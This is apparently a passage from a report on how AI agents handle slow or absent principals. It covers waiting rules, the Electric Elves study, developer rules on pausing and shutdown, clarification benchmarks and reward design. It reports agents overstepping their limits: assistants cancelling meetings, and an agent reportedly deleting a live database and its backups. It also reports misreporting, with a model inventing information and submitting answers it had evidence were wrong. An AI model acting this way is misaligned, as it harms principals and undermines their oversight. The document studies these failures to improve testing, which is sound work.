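With a new principal, the agent may have no idea how long replies take. It can then use a rule from the *ski-rental problem*, a standard puzzle in computer science. Skis cost $10 a day to rent or $100 to buy, and the skier doesn't know how many days she will ski. If she rents for ten days and then buys, she never pays more than twice what she would have paid if she had known. If she stops within ten days, renting was the cheapest choice. If she continues, she pays $200, when buying on the first day would have cost $100. Buying on the tenth day,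 after nine days of renting, lowers the limit to 1.9 times, and no other fixed day does better.

For the agent, waiting is like renting and acting is like buying. Waiting costs $7 an hour more than having acted, and acting costs $28. The agent should therefore wait four hours, until the extra cost reaches $28, and then act. Four hours is also the break-even delay in the formula.

| Reply arrives after | Wait for the reply | Act at once | Wait four hours, then act |
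|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $10 | $31 | $10 |
| Just over 4 hours | $40 | $40 | $68 |
| 24 hours | $240 | $100 | $128 |
| 72 hours | $720 | $244 | $272 |

The worst case is a reply that arrives just after the agent gives up. The agent then pays $68 instead of $40, which is 1.7 times the minimum. The ratio stays below two because the $3 an hour is part of the cost whether the agent waits or acts.

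The guarantee assumes that the hourly costs stay the same, that acting is no more harmful later than now, and that the agent can act at any moment. It also covers only expected costs, so a wrong guess can still be much worse in a particular case. If a fine is due at midnight, or each hour of waiting makes the email more confusing, the agent has to recalculate.

The rule protects against bad luck with reply times but doesn't use what the agent knows about them. With the manager who is usually at her desk, waiting four hours costs 93 cents more on average than waiting one. Once the agent has a record of her replies, it should use that record instead of the rule.

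### Buying time: the Electric Elves

An agent can also ask again, go to someone else, or postpone the deadline for the answer. Research on combining these options began with the Electric Elves, an office system that went wrong. About ten researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute used it in 2000. Each had a software assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation.

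Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe how the first version learned from users' past choices when to decide for itself and when to ask. After asking, Friday waited indefinitely, even while colleagues sat in a meeting room wondering whether its user was coming. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday made the decision. This helped, but the system still made some serious mistakes:

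- One Friday canceled a meeting with the division director because it had drawn too broad a rule from its training examples.
- Another canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly but ignoring the nuisance to everyone else.
- A fourth volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. It had learned too broad a rule, and the time limit then made it act on that rule.

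Two of the four mistakes involved the time limit, which determined when Friday would stop waiting regardless of whether it could make the decision well. Five minutes was also the wrong limit for many questions. Users took five minutes on average to reply at their desks, but about an hour on a handheld device and two days when asked whether they would give a presentation.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with *transfer-of-control strategies*. Each strategy is a planned sequence of steps that pass the decision to a person or back to the agent, or change the schedule to gain time. They write the original rule as H(5)A, meaning the human has five minutes and then the agent decides. In the strategy *e*D*e*A, the agent asks someone, delays the event, asks again and then decides for itself.

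To choose a strategy, the new Friday weighed how good its own decision would be, how likely the user was to reply, and how much waiting or rescheduling would harm the group. The table shows the value of some strategies in the researchers' model, where higher is better.

| Situation | Decide alone | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
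| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Postponing hardly helps when the user is in the office, because they will probably reply soon anyway. It makes things worse when they are unlikely to reply even with the extra time. Scerri and colleagues find that postponing is most useful between these extremes. Suppose the records project's new system is due to go live at 06:00 and the manager has missed her 17:00 reading. Postponing the launch until noon lets her see the question at her 09:00 reading, which she never misses. If she were on holiday, postponing would achieve nothing.

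Asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277 even for the small meeting with the user in the office, partly because the penalty for keeping a room full of people waiting rises exponentially in the model. Scerri and colleagues also prove that if the chance of a reply stays constant and the penalty for waiting doesn't accelerate, an agent that was right to hand over a decision should never take it back, because nothing it learns while waiting changes the comparison between waiting and deciding for itself. An agent therefore needs a time limit when each further minute of delay does more harm than the last, or when a reply becomes less likely the longer the silence lasts.

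The new version monitored most of the nearly 700 meetings that the Elves handled over seven months, and it did not repeat any of the four mistakes. It tended to make one long postponement rather than many short ones, and it could not postpone a meeting more than three times. Its remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. For most users, Friday made at least half of the postponements without asking.

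These results come from a single research group that included the system's designers and had no objective measure of the best decision. Some people also adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early, so that their assistant wouldn't treat them as late and postpone the meeting.

Users could also forbid particular actions, even if the calculation recommended them. Some banned their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime, and a user could forbid the assistant to decide anything on its own in the last five minutes before a meeting. The records manager could ban deletions in the same way. The agent's strategy for inactive accounts would then end with the agent passing the decision to someone else who has authority over the data or stopping safely, but never making the decision itself.

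### What developers' rules say about pausing

Companies that build agents publish rules about how much their models may decide alone. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which introduces the document setting out how its models should behave, OpenAI expects an agent with incomplete instructions to fill in details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) adds that a model can reduce the impact of its errors by expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. The records agent would follow this advice if it set up the logins, held back the email and told the manager what it had assumed.

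Anthropic relies more openly on judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that rules often fail to anticipate situations and can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly. They think clear rules make the most sense in a few cases, including when errors are so serious that people need to predict what the model will do. On this view, the agent could use its judgment about login names but should treat "never delete without approval" as a fixed rule, even when the project falls behind.

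Microsoft puts more weight on control. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own models, meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Suppose the new system has no room for the inactive accounts, so the records agent can finish on time only by deleting them. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent would have to report that it could not finish.

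Askell and Carlsmith of Anthropic want Claude not to undermine people with the proper authority who tell it to stop an action, even if it is confident in its reasoning. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft bars models from resisting shutdown. If a slow principal's order to stop arrives when the agent is halfway through a job, the agent should stop even if its calculation favors continuing. It should also check for new messages just before any step it cannot undo, because an order to stop may already be waiting.

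### Preparing for a late answer

If the agent acts on a guess, the real answer may arrive hours later and contradict it. How much work it then has to redo depends partly on how well it prepared. Before the first step that relies on the guess, it should save a *checkpoint*, which is a copy of the work that it can return to. It should also keep a log of its assumptions:

| Question | Assumption | Since | Work that depends on it | How to undo it |
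|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, date format | Day-month-year | Tuesday 18:00 | 12 reports | Change the setting and rerun them |
| L1, login names | Customers keep their old names | Tuesday 18:30 | 3,000 logins, email held back | Return to the checkpoint and set them up again |

The fourth column is the most useful when an answer arrives. Suppose the agent has worked for 14 hours since it guessed about login names, but only four of those hours depended on the guess. If the guess was wrong, correcting it costs $60 with the log, whereas without the log the agent might have to return to the checkpoint and redo all 14 hours for $210.

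Where possible, the agent should also separate work based on different guesses. If the logins and the reports share one checkpoint, undoing the logins would also undo the reports, even though nothing was wrong with them.

### Deciding what to redo

If a late answer confirms the guess, the agent records that the manager has approved it. If the answer is different, the agent should stop the affected work immediately and then review the work it has already done.

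Before acting on an answer, the agent should check that it still fits the facts. If the agent asked about merging duplicates and has since found many more, it can apply the answer to the pairs the principal knew about, but it should tell her the new number before merging the rest.

An agent should redo wrong work only where the result still matters. If the manager asks for a different date format after the agent has produced 12 reports, it should rerun the ones that people will use and can leave drafts that nobody will open again. If anything wrong has already gone to customers, the agent should fix it and draft a correction to send them once the manager approves the wording. If redoing the work would take longer than she is likely to expect, say two days, the agent should tell her and let her choose, because she didn't know about the extra work when she answered the question.

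### Partial and contradictory answers

The manager may answer only one of three questions in a batch. The agent can act on that answer, but the other two are still open. She has clearly read the message, but she may have run out of time, so her silence about them is not agreement.

An answer can also settle only part of a question. If the principal replies "merge them, but not the business customers", the agent can merge the pairs of accounts that clearly belong to private individuals. It keeps the rest separate and asks a narrower question, such as whether an account with a tax number always belongs to a business. If a reply has two plausible meanings, the agent can start with the steps both meanings require.

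When two replies from the same person conflict, the agent should usually follow the one she wrote later. Messages can arrive out of order, so the agent should consider when she wrote each one and which facts she had seen. Suppose she writes "merge all of them" on a train with no signal, then reads the agent's latest report at the office and replies "leave them alone". The message from the train may arrive last. If the agent can't tell which message she wrote later and one of them tells it to stop, it should stop while it finds out.

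When two people give conflicting replies, the agent needs to work out who has authority over the decision. The sales director may be entitled to choose login names but not to decide how long the company keeps customers' data. If the agent can't tell who is responsible, it should keep everything compatible with either answer, quote both replies in one message to both people, and ask which one to follow.

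### When to withdraw a question

An agent should withdraw a question when no answer could change what it does next or lead it to correct what it has done. It may have found the answer in a record the manager would accept, or the work may no longer be needed. For example, if the company decides to keep the old login page, nobody has to choose between login names.

An agent that acts on a guess should keep its question open, because the reply could still correct a mistake. It should also update the question: "I have set up the logins with customers' old names. I need your answer before the email goes out at noon on Wednesday." The manager can then see what the agent has done and how long she has to change it.

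Sometimes a reply arrives after the agent has withdrawn the question. It should still read the reply, which may contradict what it found.

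## Testing how well AI agents ask

To test how well agents ask questions, researchers usually take a task that agents can already do and remove a detail needed to complete it. A second AI model plays the person who gave the instructions. It has the missing detail but reveals it only if the agent asks.

Researchers could base a test on the records project by writing complete instructions, including a rule for merging accounts, and then deleting that rule. They would compare three kinds of run: with the full instructions, without the rule and with nobody to ask, and without the rule but with a simulated manager to ask. If the agent succeeds with the full instructions but fails when it has nobody to ask, it needed the rule and could not guess it. The third kind of run shows how much of the lost performance the agent recovers by asking.

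A simulated user who misunderstands good questions makes them look bad in the results. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which agents use apps on someone's behalf, checked 312 of its simulated user's replies by hand and found only four wrong.

### HiL-Bench

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, built 300 tasks of this kind. Half are programming tasks, and half require a database query in the language SQL. Experts hid 1,131 pieces of information, called *blockers*, or about 3.8 per task:

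- **Missing information (42%).** An instruction says to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database but not how quick they must be.
- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** An instruction mentions countries in the Middle East, and people draw up that list differently.
- **Contradictions (22%).** An instruction requests statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

The agent cannot look up the answers or reliably guess them. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking questions but could solve once they had all the answers.

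Agents discover most blockers only after they start work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the SQL instructions but not the databases, it asked about 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% with full access. This supports the earlier advice that an agent should scan its material before it sends a batch of questions.

The simulated person is a language model with a list of the blockers. It answers questions that target one of them and replies "irrelevant question" to any others.

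The benchmark's main score for questions, Ask-F1, combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and *recall* is the share of blockers that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

**Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent uncovers four of them with 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%, while an ordinary average would be 44%.

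The table shows results for four models that were current in April 2026. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts worked.

| Tasks and model | Solved with full information | Solved when able to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| SQL, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
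| SQL, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Programming, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Programming, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The paper's text gives the best results with questions as 38% for SQL and 12% for programming, slightly different from its table.

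Success falls this much because the agent has to resolve every blocker in a task. If Claude has a 61% chance of asking about each of four blockers, and the chances are independent, it asks about all four only 14% of the time. With three attempts, the chance that it asks about all four at least once rises to 36%, close to the 39.3% of SQL tasks it solved.

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average. Gemini asked 6.6 per SQL task, but only about a third targeted a blocker. Claude sometimes noticed a problem without acting on it. In 20 failed SQL runs, it pursued the wrong goal or invented information, and in eight of those it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

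Newer models do much better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* is a ranking by Scale AI, whose researchers built the test. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. Claude Opus 4.6 had 38.3, about half the top score. The scores are unlabeled, but their error margins roughly fit percentages of 300 tasks solved. Opus 4.6 has only 24 in the paper, so it is safer to compare models within the ranking.

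Scale Labs reports that the leading agents solve about 99% of fully specified tasks in a newer version of the collection that supplied HiL-Bench's programming tasks. Poor questions may not explain the whole 20-point gap between that result and HiL-Bench, because the two sets of tasks differ. It is also unclear from the ranking whether newer models ask better questions or just more of them.

HiL-Bench cannot show whether an agent knows when a question is not worth asking, because every blocker in the benchmark prevents a correct solution and the agent should ask about all of them. In real instructions, the agent can find the answer to many gaps itself, or guess with little risk, as with the date format.

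### Gaps that may not matter

LHAW, the collection that Pu and colleagues published in February 2026, includes gaps of that kind. An AI model picks out details in a task's instructions and estimates how important and how guessable each one is. The program then removes one or two. The researchers run agents on each new version several times and sort the versions by the results rather than by the model's estimates.

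Of the 285 versions in the collection, the agents failed every time on 121 and had varying results on another 94. On the other 70, they reliably worked out what was missing, so asking about it would waste the person's time.

The table shows results for four models from late 2025 on 100 short jobs that use software tools. Again, a job counts as a success if the model completes it in at least one of three attempts.

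| Model | Full instructions | Detail missing, nobody to ask | Detail missing, able to ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Sonnet and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked many more questions and gained less than half as much per question. Asking more often helped on code repairs, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs and raised its success rate from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked in 11% and gained nothing.

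Pu and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the user. Sonnet asked 266 questions when the user was a supervisor sitting with it and waiting to help, and 124 when the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points with the supervisor's answers and by 16.7 with the executive's. The 142 extra questions to the supervisor added only 8.9 points, or 0.06 each, compared with 0.13 for each question to the executive. Sonnet apparently dropped many of its less useful questions when told to limit interruptions.

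But the simulated user replied immediately in every version, including the one with the busy executive, so the experiment varied the stated cost of a question (κ) but not the wait for an answer.

### What agents do when nobody answers

In two other tests, the agent can ask questions but gets no reply. These show how it handles missing information without testing how it uses answers.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running, where mistakes can be severe. In one case it cites, an agent working on a test system for PocketOS reportedly deleted the company's live database and backups.

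The benchmark has 69 basic tasks, such as deleting old branches of a program's code or undoing a release. Each comes in 32 wordings, which makes 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would affect shared or live systems. The environment and the correct action stay the same across all wordings of a task. A program compares the system before and after each run to check whether the agent changed the right thing and nothing else.

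Agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and software. Across all runs, the range was 27% to 46%.

Vagueness about the target reduced performance most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of actions were correct and no broader than necessary, but with the vaguest wording, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were. Agents were almost as likely to act when the harm from a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). In the terms used for the records project, they gave little weight to *H*, the irreversible loss.

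The study also ran one model, Codex-5.1-mini, under two *harnesses*. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, carries out its actions and delivers its messages.

| Share of all runs | Codex harness | OpenCode harness |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a question | 31.8% | 10.5% |
| Stopped with only a plan or analysis | 18.6% | 25.7% |
| Did the right thing and nothing more | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Changed the wrong thing or did too much | 32.6% | 32.2% |

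Ji and colleagues suggest that the Codex harness has a more prominent tool for questioning the user. If so, how often a model asks depends partly on the harness. Although the model asked three times as often under the Codex harness, it took harmful actions just as often (last row). It seems to have asked mostly when it would otherwise have stopped or acted correctly.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared harnesses on a larger scale. It tested five models on 48 tasks under four harnesses. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

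The researchers scored whether the agent completed the task and whether it kept to the constraints. Success required both.

| Instructions | Completed | Kept to the constraints | Both | Estimate if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

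For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the results of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same agent's results when given complete instructions. This is optimistic because it assumes that any question gets the agent all the missing information.

An agent notices a missing goal because it doesn't know what to produce. When a constraint is missing, it still knows what to produce, so it finishes the job and breaks a rule it never saw. The estimated gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in only about 4% of these runs, if the tasks they asked about were typical. Counting violations of an unstated rule is reasonable because principals do forget to state rules. If the records manager forgot to say that the legal department's archive is off limits, a careful agent would check before opening it.

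The harness also affected how often agents asked. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in 26.6% of runs under a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% under the other three. A result for a model alone is therefore a poor guide to how often it will ask inside a particular product.

### Events that arrive during work

An agent that keeps working while it waits also has to handle the answer when it comes. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar skill with messages from other agents. In each of 200 tasks, a main agent hands parts of the job to helper agents and keeps working. The helpers' results arrive one at a time. Some come late but overrule earlier information, some are out of date, and some repeat an earlier report. In one task, an older offer arrives after the main agent has agreed on a price of $42 and saved it, and the agent should leave the agreement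 unchanged.

For each event, the researchers listed what the agent must change, preserve, avoid and check again. Half of the score depends on meeting those requirements and half on the final result. The nine agents scored between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100. Recovery programs written specifically for the events scored at least 96, so the requirements were achievable.

| Event | Average score |
|---|---|
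| A result repeats an earlier one | 8.6 |
| A helper fails | 12.2 |
| An authoritative result arrives late | 29.1 |
| An out-of-date result arrives | 40.2 |

These averages include zeros for runs in which the main agent finished before the result arrived, so they partly measure how often the agent failed to wait. An agent with a slow principal can make the same mistake by declaring the job done before its question is answered.

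The nine agents completed 26.0% of tasks on average when results arrived one at a time and 29.7% when they all arrived together. When the researchers told three of the agents to make a new plan after every result, those agents' scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. Knowing which work a message affects seems to be the harder part. To work that out, an agent could use a log of assumptions like the one for the records project.

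Helper agents differ from principals in that a late result from a helper may be wrong, while a late answer from the manager usually settles the matter. The list of what to change, preserve, avoid and check would work equally well for scoring an agent's response to the manager.

### Questions in everyday use

Benchmarks rely on invented gaps, but Anthropic's data from February 2026 come from real work and cover 500,000 completed Claude Code turns. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. In another 21% of cases, it needed diagnostic information or test results.

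The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The software company Cosmic reports in a blog post about the study that, on the most complex tasks, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. The figures also fit a much simpler explanation. Complex tasks take more steps, so an agent that stopped to ask at random would do so more often in those turns. An agent that used no judgment and had a 1% chance of asking at each step would ask in about 10% of 10-step turns and 18% of 20-step turns.

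The data also leave out the questions that Claude should have asked but didn't. The most common reason people interrupted Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Some of those interruptions may have answered a question that Claude never asked.

To judge whether a question was well chosen, a researcher needs to know what the agent would have done without the answer. Logs can't show this because they record only what happened, but a benchmark can run the same task with and without the answer. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks.

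The logs are still useful for deciding what a benchmark should hide from the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions, in which people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A realistic test would mostly hide decisions about what to do and count many questions about how to do it as unnecessary.

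### What Ask-F1 leaves out when answers are slow

Ask-F1 doesn't measure how long an agent waits for answers. If a principal takes 24 hours to reply, an agent that sends four good questions in a single message has its answers after 24 hours. An agent that sends the same questions one at a time, waiting for each answer before sending the next, needs 96 hours. Both agents have an Ask-F1 of 100% because they ask about every blocker and waste no questions.

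HiL-Bench would rate the faster agent lower. Its simulated person matches each message to at most one blocker and leaves any others unanswered. The agent that combined its questions would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 25% and an Ask-F1 of 40%. It would also fail the task unless it asked again.

This rule makes sense for the benchmark's purpose because it prevents an agent from fishing for several answers with one broad question. LHAW also discourages combined questions. An AI judge flagged problems with question quality in 97% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked questions, and the most common problem across all models was combining several questions into one. Developers who train or choose agents by such scores may get agents that ask one question at a time.

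*AppWorld-UL* reports that some agents ask several questions in one step and then apply the answers to the wrong questions. Labels such as M1 and D1 make this mistake less likely. A benchmark could have agents submit a list of labeled questions, then count each question when calculating precision and each message when calculating delay.

Under Ask-F1, an agent also gets the same credit for asking a question at the start of a job as for asking it after ten hours of work on a wrong guess. The metric weights all blockers equally, so failing to ask about a deletion lowers the score as much as failing to ask about a date format.

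### How close existing tests come

None of these benchmarks varies how long a person takes to reply. The simulated person in HiL-Bench and LHAW answers at once, and no one ever answers in the DevOps study or AM-Bench.

Other experiments cover part of the problem. Gulati and colleagues varied when a missing detail arrived, but the agents didn't choose when to ask for it. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) did something similar on a smaller scale, sending a detail or correction while a model was still reasoning about a math or image problem. Accuracy was lower when the message came later, partly because some models had already answered. In *AsyncTool* (2026), agents must choose between waiting and switching to another task, but they are waiting for software tools, which, unlike principals, don't have limited attention and can't authorize actions.

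The purchasing experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest, because it varied how often the simulated person was available. But a controlling program decided when to ask by following a fixed policy, so the experiment did not test the language model's judgment. The person also always replied eventually, and the agents never acted on a guess.

Telling a model about a delay is not enough to make it behave sensibly. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) tested small models that could request help with a question. One of them, Phi-4-mini-instruct, requested help less often as the stated delay grew to 20 seconds, with its rate falling from 68.6% to 29.7%, but the rate was back up to 70.8% at 150 seconds. Raising the penalty for requesting help from 0.1 to 1.5 points changed the models' request rates by only −6.6 to +2.4 percentage points, when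 maximizing the expected score would have required cuts of 15.8 to 100 percentage points. Larger models may do better, as Sonnet did with the busy executive, but a test should check this.

Missing replies are a problem for harnesses as well as models. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) found that four of the five harnesses it tested wait indefinitely when nobody answers a request for approval. This prevents the software from approving an action on the person's behalf, but it stalls the agent's turn. In a test with missing replies, such a harness would hang unless the agent could continue other work in the meantime.

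No published benchmark seems to combine an agent that decides when to ask with a person who may reply late or never.

### A test with slow and missing replies

Such a test needs a simulated clock. Each action takes a set amount of simulated time. When the agent chooses to wait, the clock jumps to the next event, so a 24-hour wait takes only seconds to run.

Every task should appear under several reply patterns, with everything else unchanged:

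| Pattern | When the reply comes | What the agent has to do well |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At once | Recognize gaps and ask about them |
| Fixed delay | After 24 hours | Combine questions and do independent work |
| Contact windows | At 09:00 or 17:00 | Foresee questions before a window closes |
| Irregular | After ten minutes on average nine times out of ten, otherwise after ten hours on average | Revise the expected wait as the silence continues |
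| Unreliable | After eight hours, except that one message in five gets no reply | Choose defaults and decide whether to ask again |
| Silent | Never | Finish what it safely can and stop |

Half of the runs should include the principal's reply pattern in the instructions, and the other half should leave the agent to learn it from experience. An agent that does well only when told the pattern can plan around a delay but can't recognize one on its own.

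Each task should contain several kinds of gap:

- a rule that only the principal knows, such as which accounts to merge
- a fact that the agent can find in the files
- a choice for which a guess is cheap to correct
- a question that depends on the answer to another
- an irreversible step that the instructions don't authorize, such as deleting accounts

Some tasks should have no gaps, so an agent that always asks does badly on them. Others should include an irreversible step that the principal has authorized, such as sending routine emails. Otherwise an agent could earn a perfect safety record by refusing every such step.

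The tests need separate cases for late answers. Some answers should contradict a guess the agent has already acted on, and some should settle only one of three questions. At least one message should order the agent to stop. The scoring method in Async-RBench fits these cases well. If the manager replies late that customers should log in with their email addresses, the agent must change the logins, preserve the finished reports, hold back the email announcing the old login names, and check that the new logins work.

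The test should report five scores:

| Score | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Task success | Compare the result with the best one that the agent could have reached with the replies it received |
| Elapsed time | Count simulated hours from start to finish, including waiting |
| Human minutes | Add a set time for each interruption to the time needed to read each message and answer each question |
| Rework | Count the hours the agent spends undoing or replacing its own work |
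| Unauthorized actions | Compare the system before and after the run with a list of what the agent was allowed to change |

An example shows why one score is not enough. A 20-hour job has four gaps, and an agent that looks through the material can find them all in the first hour. Each gap holds up two hours of work, and the other 12 hours of work don't depend on the gaps. Three gaps concern choices that the agent can reverse, while the fourth concerns deletion. The principal replies after 24 hours. Each message interrupts her for five minutes, and each answer takes her two more minutes.

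| | Asks one question at a time and waits | Sends one batch and does independent work | Sends one batch and also acts on reversible guesses | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elapsed time | 116 hours | 33 hours | 29 hours | 20 hours |
| Human minutes | 28 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Rework | None | None | 2 hours | None |
| Unauthorized actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ask-F1, counting each question separately | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

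The second agent sends its batch after one hour and gets the answers at hour 25. By then it has finished the work that didn't depend on the answers, and it needs eight more hours for the rest. The third agent uses the wait to build on its three reversible guesses. One guess turns out to be wrong, so after hour 25 the agent spends two hours correcting it and two on the deletion. Ask-F1 is the same for the first three agents, although one takes four times as long as another.

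The first four scores can be combined into a single cost if the principal sets a price for each hour and minute. Unauthorized actions should stay separate, because otherwise the agent that never asks could make up for a forbidden deletion by finishing early.

A test needs a different definition of success when no reply comes, because no agent can complete this job properly without the answer about deletion. The best possible result is to finish the other 18 hours of work, record the three guesses, and leave the inactive accounts alone. The first agent would still be waiting for its first answer, while the second would have done 12 hours of work and the third 18.

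Detecting rare mistakes takes many runs. An agent that takes no unauthorized action in 300 runs could still take one about 1% of the time. A test with 100 tasks, six reply patterns and three attempts at each combination would have 1,800 runs per agent. If the agent took no unauthorized action in any of them, its true rate would probably be below 0.2%, although repeated attempts at the same task provide less evidence than new tasks would. Testers should report the harness as well as the model, since the same model can ask three times as often under one harness as under another.

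The reply times and human minutes should come from real people where possible. Logs such as those in TraceLab could supply a realistic pattern of delays. Researchers could also give a sample of the agents' messages to people with other work to do, then measure how long they take to answer and how often they misunderstand the question. This could reveal problems that a simulated manager would miss because it reads every line, such as a real manager skipping the paragraph about deletion in a long message.

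## Training AI agents to ask slow principals

Test scores can also be used to train an agent. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent attempts many tasks, and a training program makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. What the agent learns about asking depends on what the reward measures and who answers its questions during training.

### Why ordinary training discourages questions

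A common training reward is 1 if the finished work passes a check and 0 if it fails. Suppose two copies of the records agent don't know which accounts to merge. One asks, and the other guesses and happens to be right. Both earn 1, so training reinforces the lucky guess as strongly as the question, and it would do the same if the guess were about deletion.

Asking would still get a higher average reward than guessing if somebody answered. An agent whose guesses are right 80% of the time would average 0.8 by guessing and 1 by asking. But as Scale Labs points out, the standard programming benchmarks give complete instructions and score only the result. An agent that trains on such tasks wastes a step whenever it asks a question.

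Rating each reply as soon as it appears has a similar effect, because the benefit of asking a question comes later. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply contained finished code based on wrong assumptions, and another asked which method to use. The code got a higher helpfulness rating because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero when the code was checked, because one program was wrong and the other reply contained no program yet. The question scored clearly higher only when the reward included the next two or three turns of the conversation.

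### Rewarding useful questions

In the HiL-Bench experiment, Scale Labs rewarded the questions themselves. It trained Qwen3 32B, an openly available language model, on tasks with several hidden gaps, or blockers. SQL queries and software repairs each had 120 training tasks and 30 held-out tasks for testing. The reward had three parts:

- +0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker
- −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question
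- at the end, the share of the task's blockers that the agent had asked about

The researchers did not use Ask-F1 itself as the reward, because one score at the end of a task gives the model little guidance about which questions were good.

The table shows the results from *HiL Bench*, again counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts worked.

| Held-out tasks | Before training | After training on the other kind of task | After training on the same kind |
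|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Software, Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| SQL, solved | 11% | – | 24% |
| Software, solved | 1% | – | 7% |

The reward did not depend on whether the agent solved the task, so the extra solutions apparently came from better questions. But with 30 tasks, a gain of 13 points is about four tasks and a gain of 6 points is about two, so the improvement in Ask-F1 is stronger evidence. The transfer between SQL and software suggests that the model learned something general about noticing missing information, although the same simulated person answered its questions in both.

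This reward encourages agents to ask questions fairly freely. In a task with four blockers, a useful question earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55, while a useless one loses 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of addressing a blocker. That threshold may suit a person who answers immediately, but it is low for interrupting a busy manager.

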